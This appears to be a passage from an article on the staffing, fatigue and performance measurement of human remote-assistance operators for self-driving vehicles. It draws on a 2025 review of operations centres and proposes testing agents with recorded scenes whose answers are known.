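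The number of robots per operator and the workload at any given moment would be the same in both cases. But the people working 56 hours would have less time to recover, and might take longer to notice a problem or work out what a robot needs. Waymo's figure of about 70 agents on duty would require at least 294 full-time employees. The ratio of vehicles to agents on duty therefore does not show whether the company employs enough people to cover the shifts.

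Understaffing can also raise the workload within a shift. If one of ten agents is off sick and nobody replaces them, the other nine each get 11% more requests. If their utilisation was 70%, it would rise to 78%. In the simple queueing model for a single operator, the average wait would rise by half, from 70 seconds to 105. The wait would increase less in a large shared queue, but the remaining agents would still have fewer chances to rest.

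Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, drew on visits to self-driving vehicle centres and on research into established operations centres in other fields. They recommend treating remote assistance as critical to safety until there is enough evidence that it introduces no risk. They suggest breaks or side tasks to help staff stay focused during long shifts, but a side task has to be easy to drop or it will delay the response to the next request.

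A change of shift creates a risk because the outgoing operator knows things that the next one does not. Rudin and colleagues distinguish centres that assign vehicles to particular agents from those that send each request to whoever is free. An agent with assigned vehicles has to hand over the state of several vehicles. An agent who takes requests when free may have little to hand over except wider problems, such as a closed road or a power cut, but starts every request with an unfamiliar scene.

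Rudin and colleagues also propose ten measures of a centre's performance, including the response time to stopped vehicles and the number of collisions that involve remote assistance. None of them covers fatigue, workload or the share of wrong answers. The wrong answer in Austin would not have counted as a collision because the car hit nothing, so a centre could do well on that measure while its agents repeatedly made the same mistake.

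A company could get better evidence by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into its agents' normal work. If 70 agents worked each of three eight-hour shifts and each got ten scenes per shift, the company would collect 2,100 test answers a day. An error rate of 1% would produce about 630 errors a month, enough to compare the first hour of a shift with the last, or night shifts with day shifts. If agents also rated their fatigue, the company could check whether the same person made more mistakes when tired. The scenes would have to look exactly like real requests, since agents who recognised a test would probably take more care.
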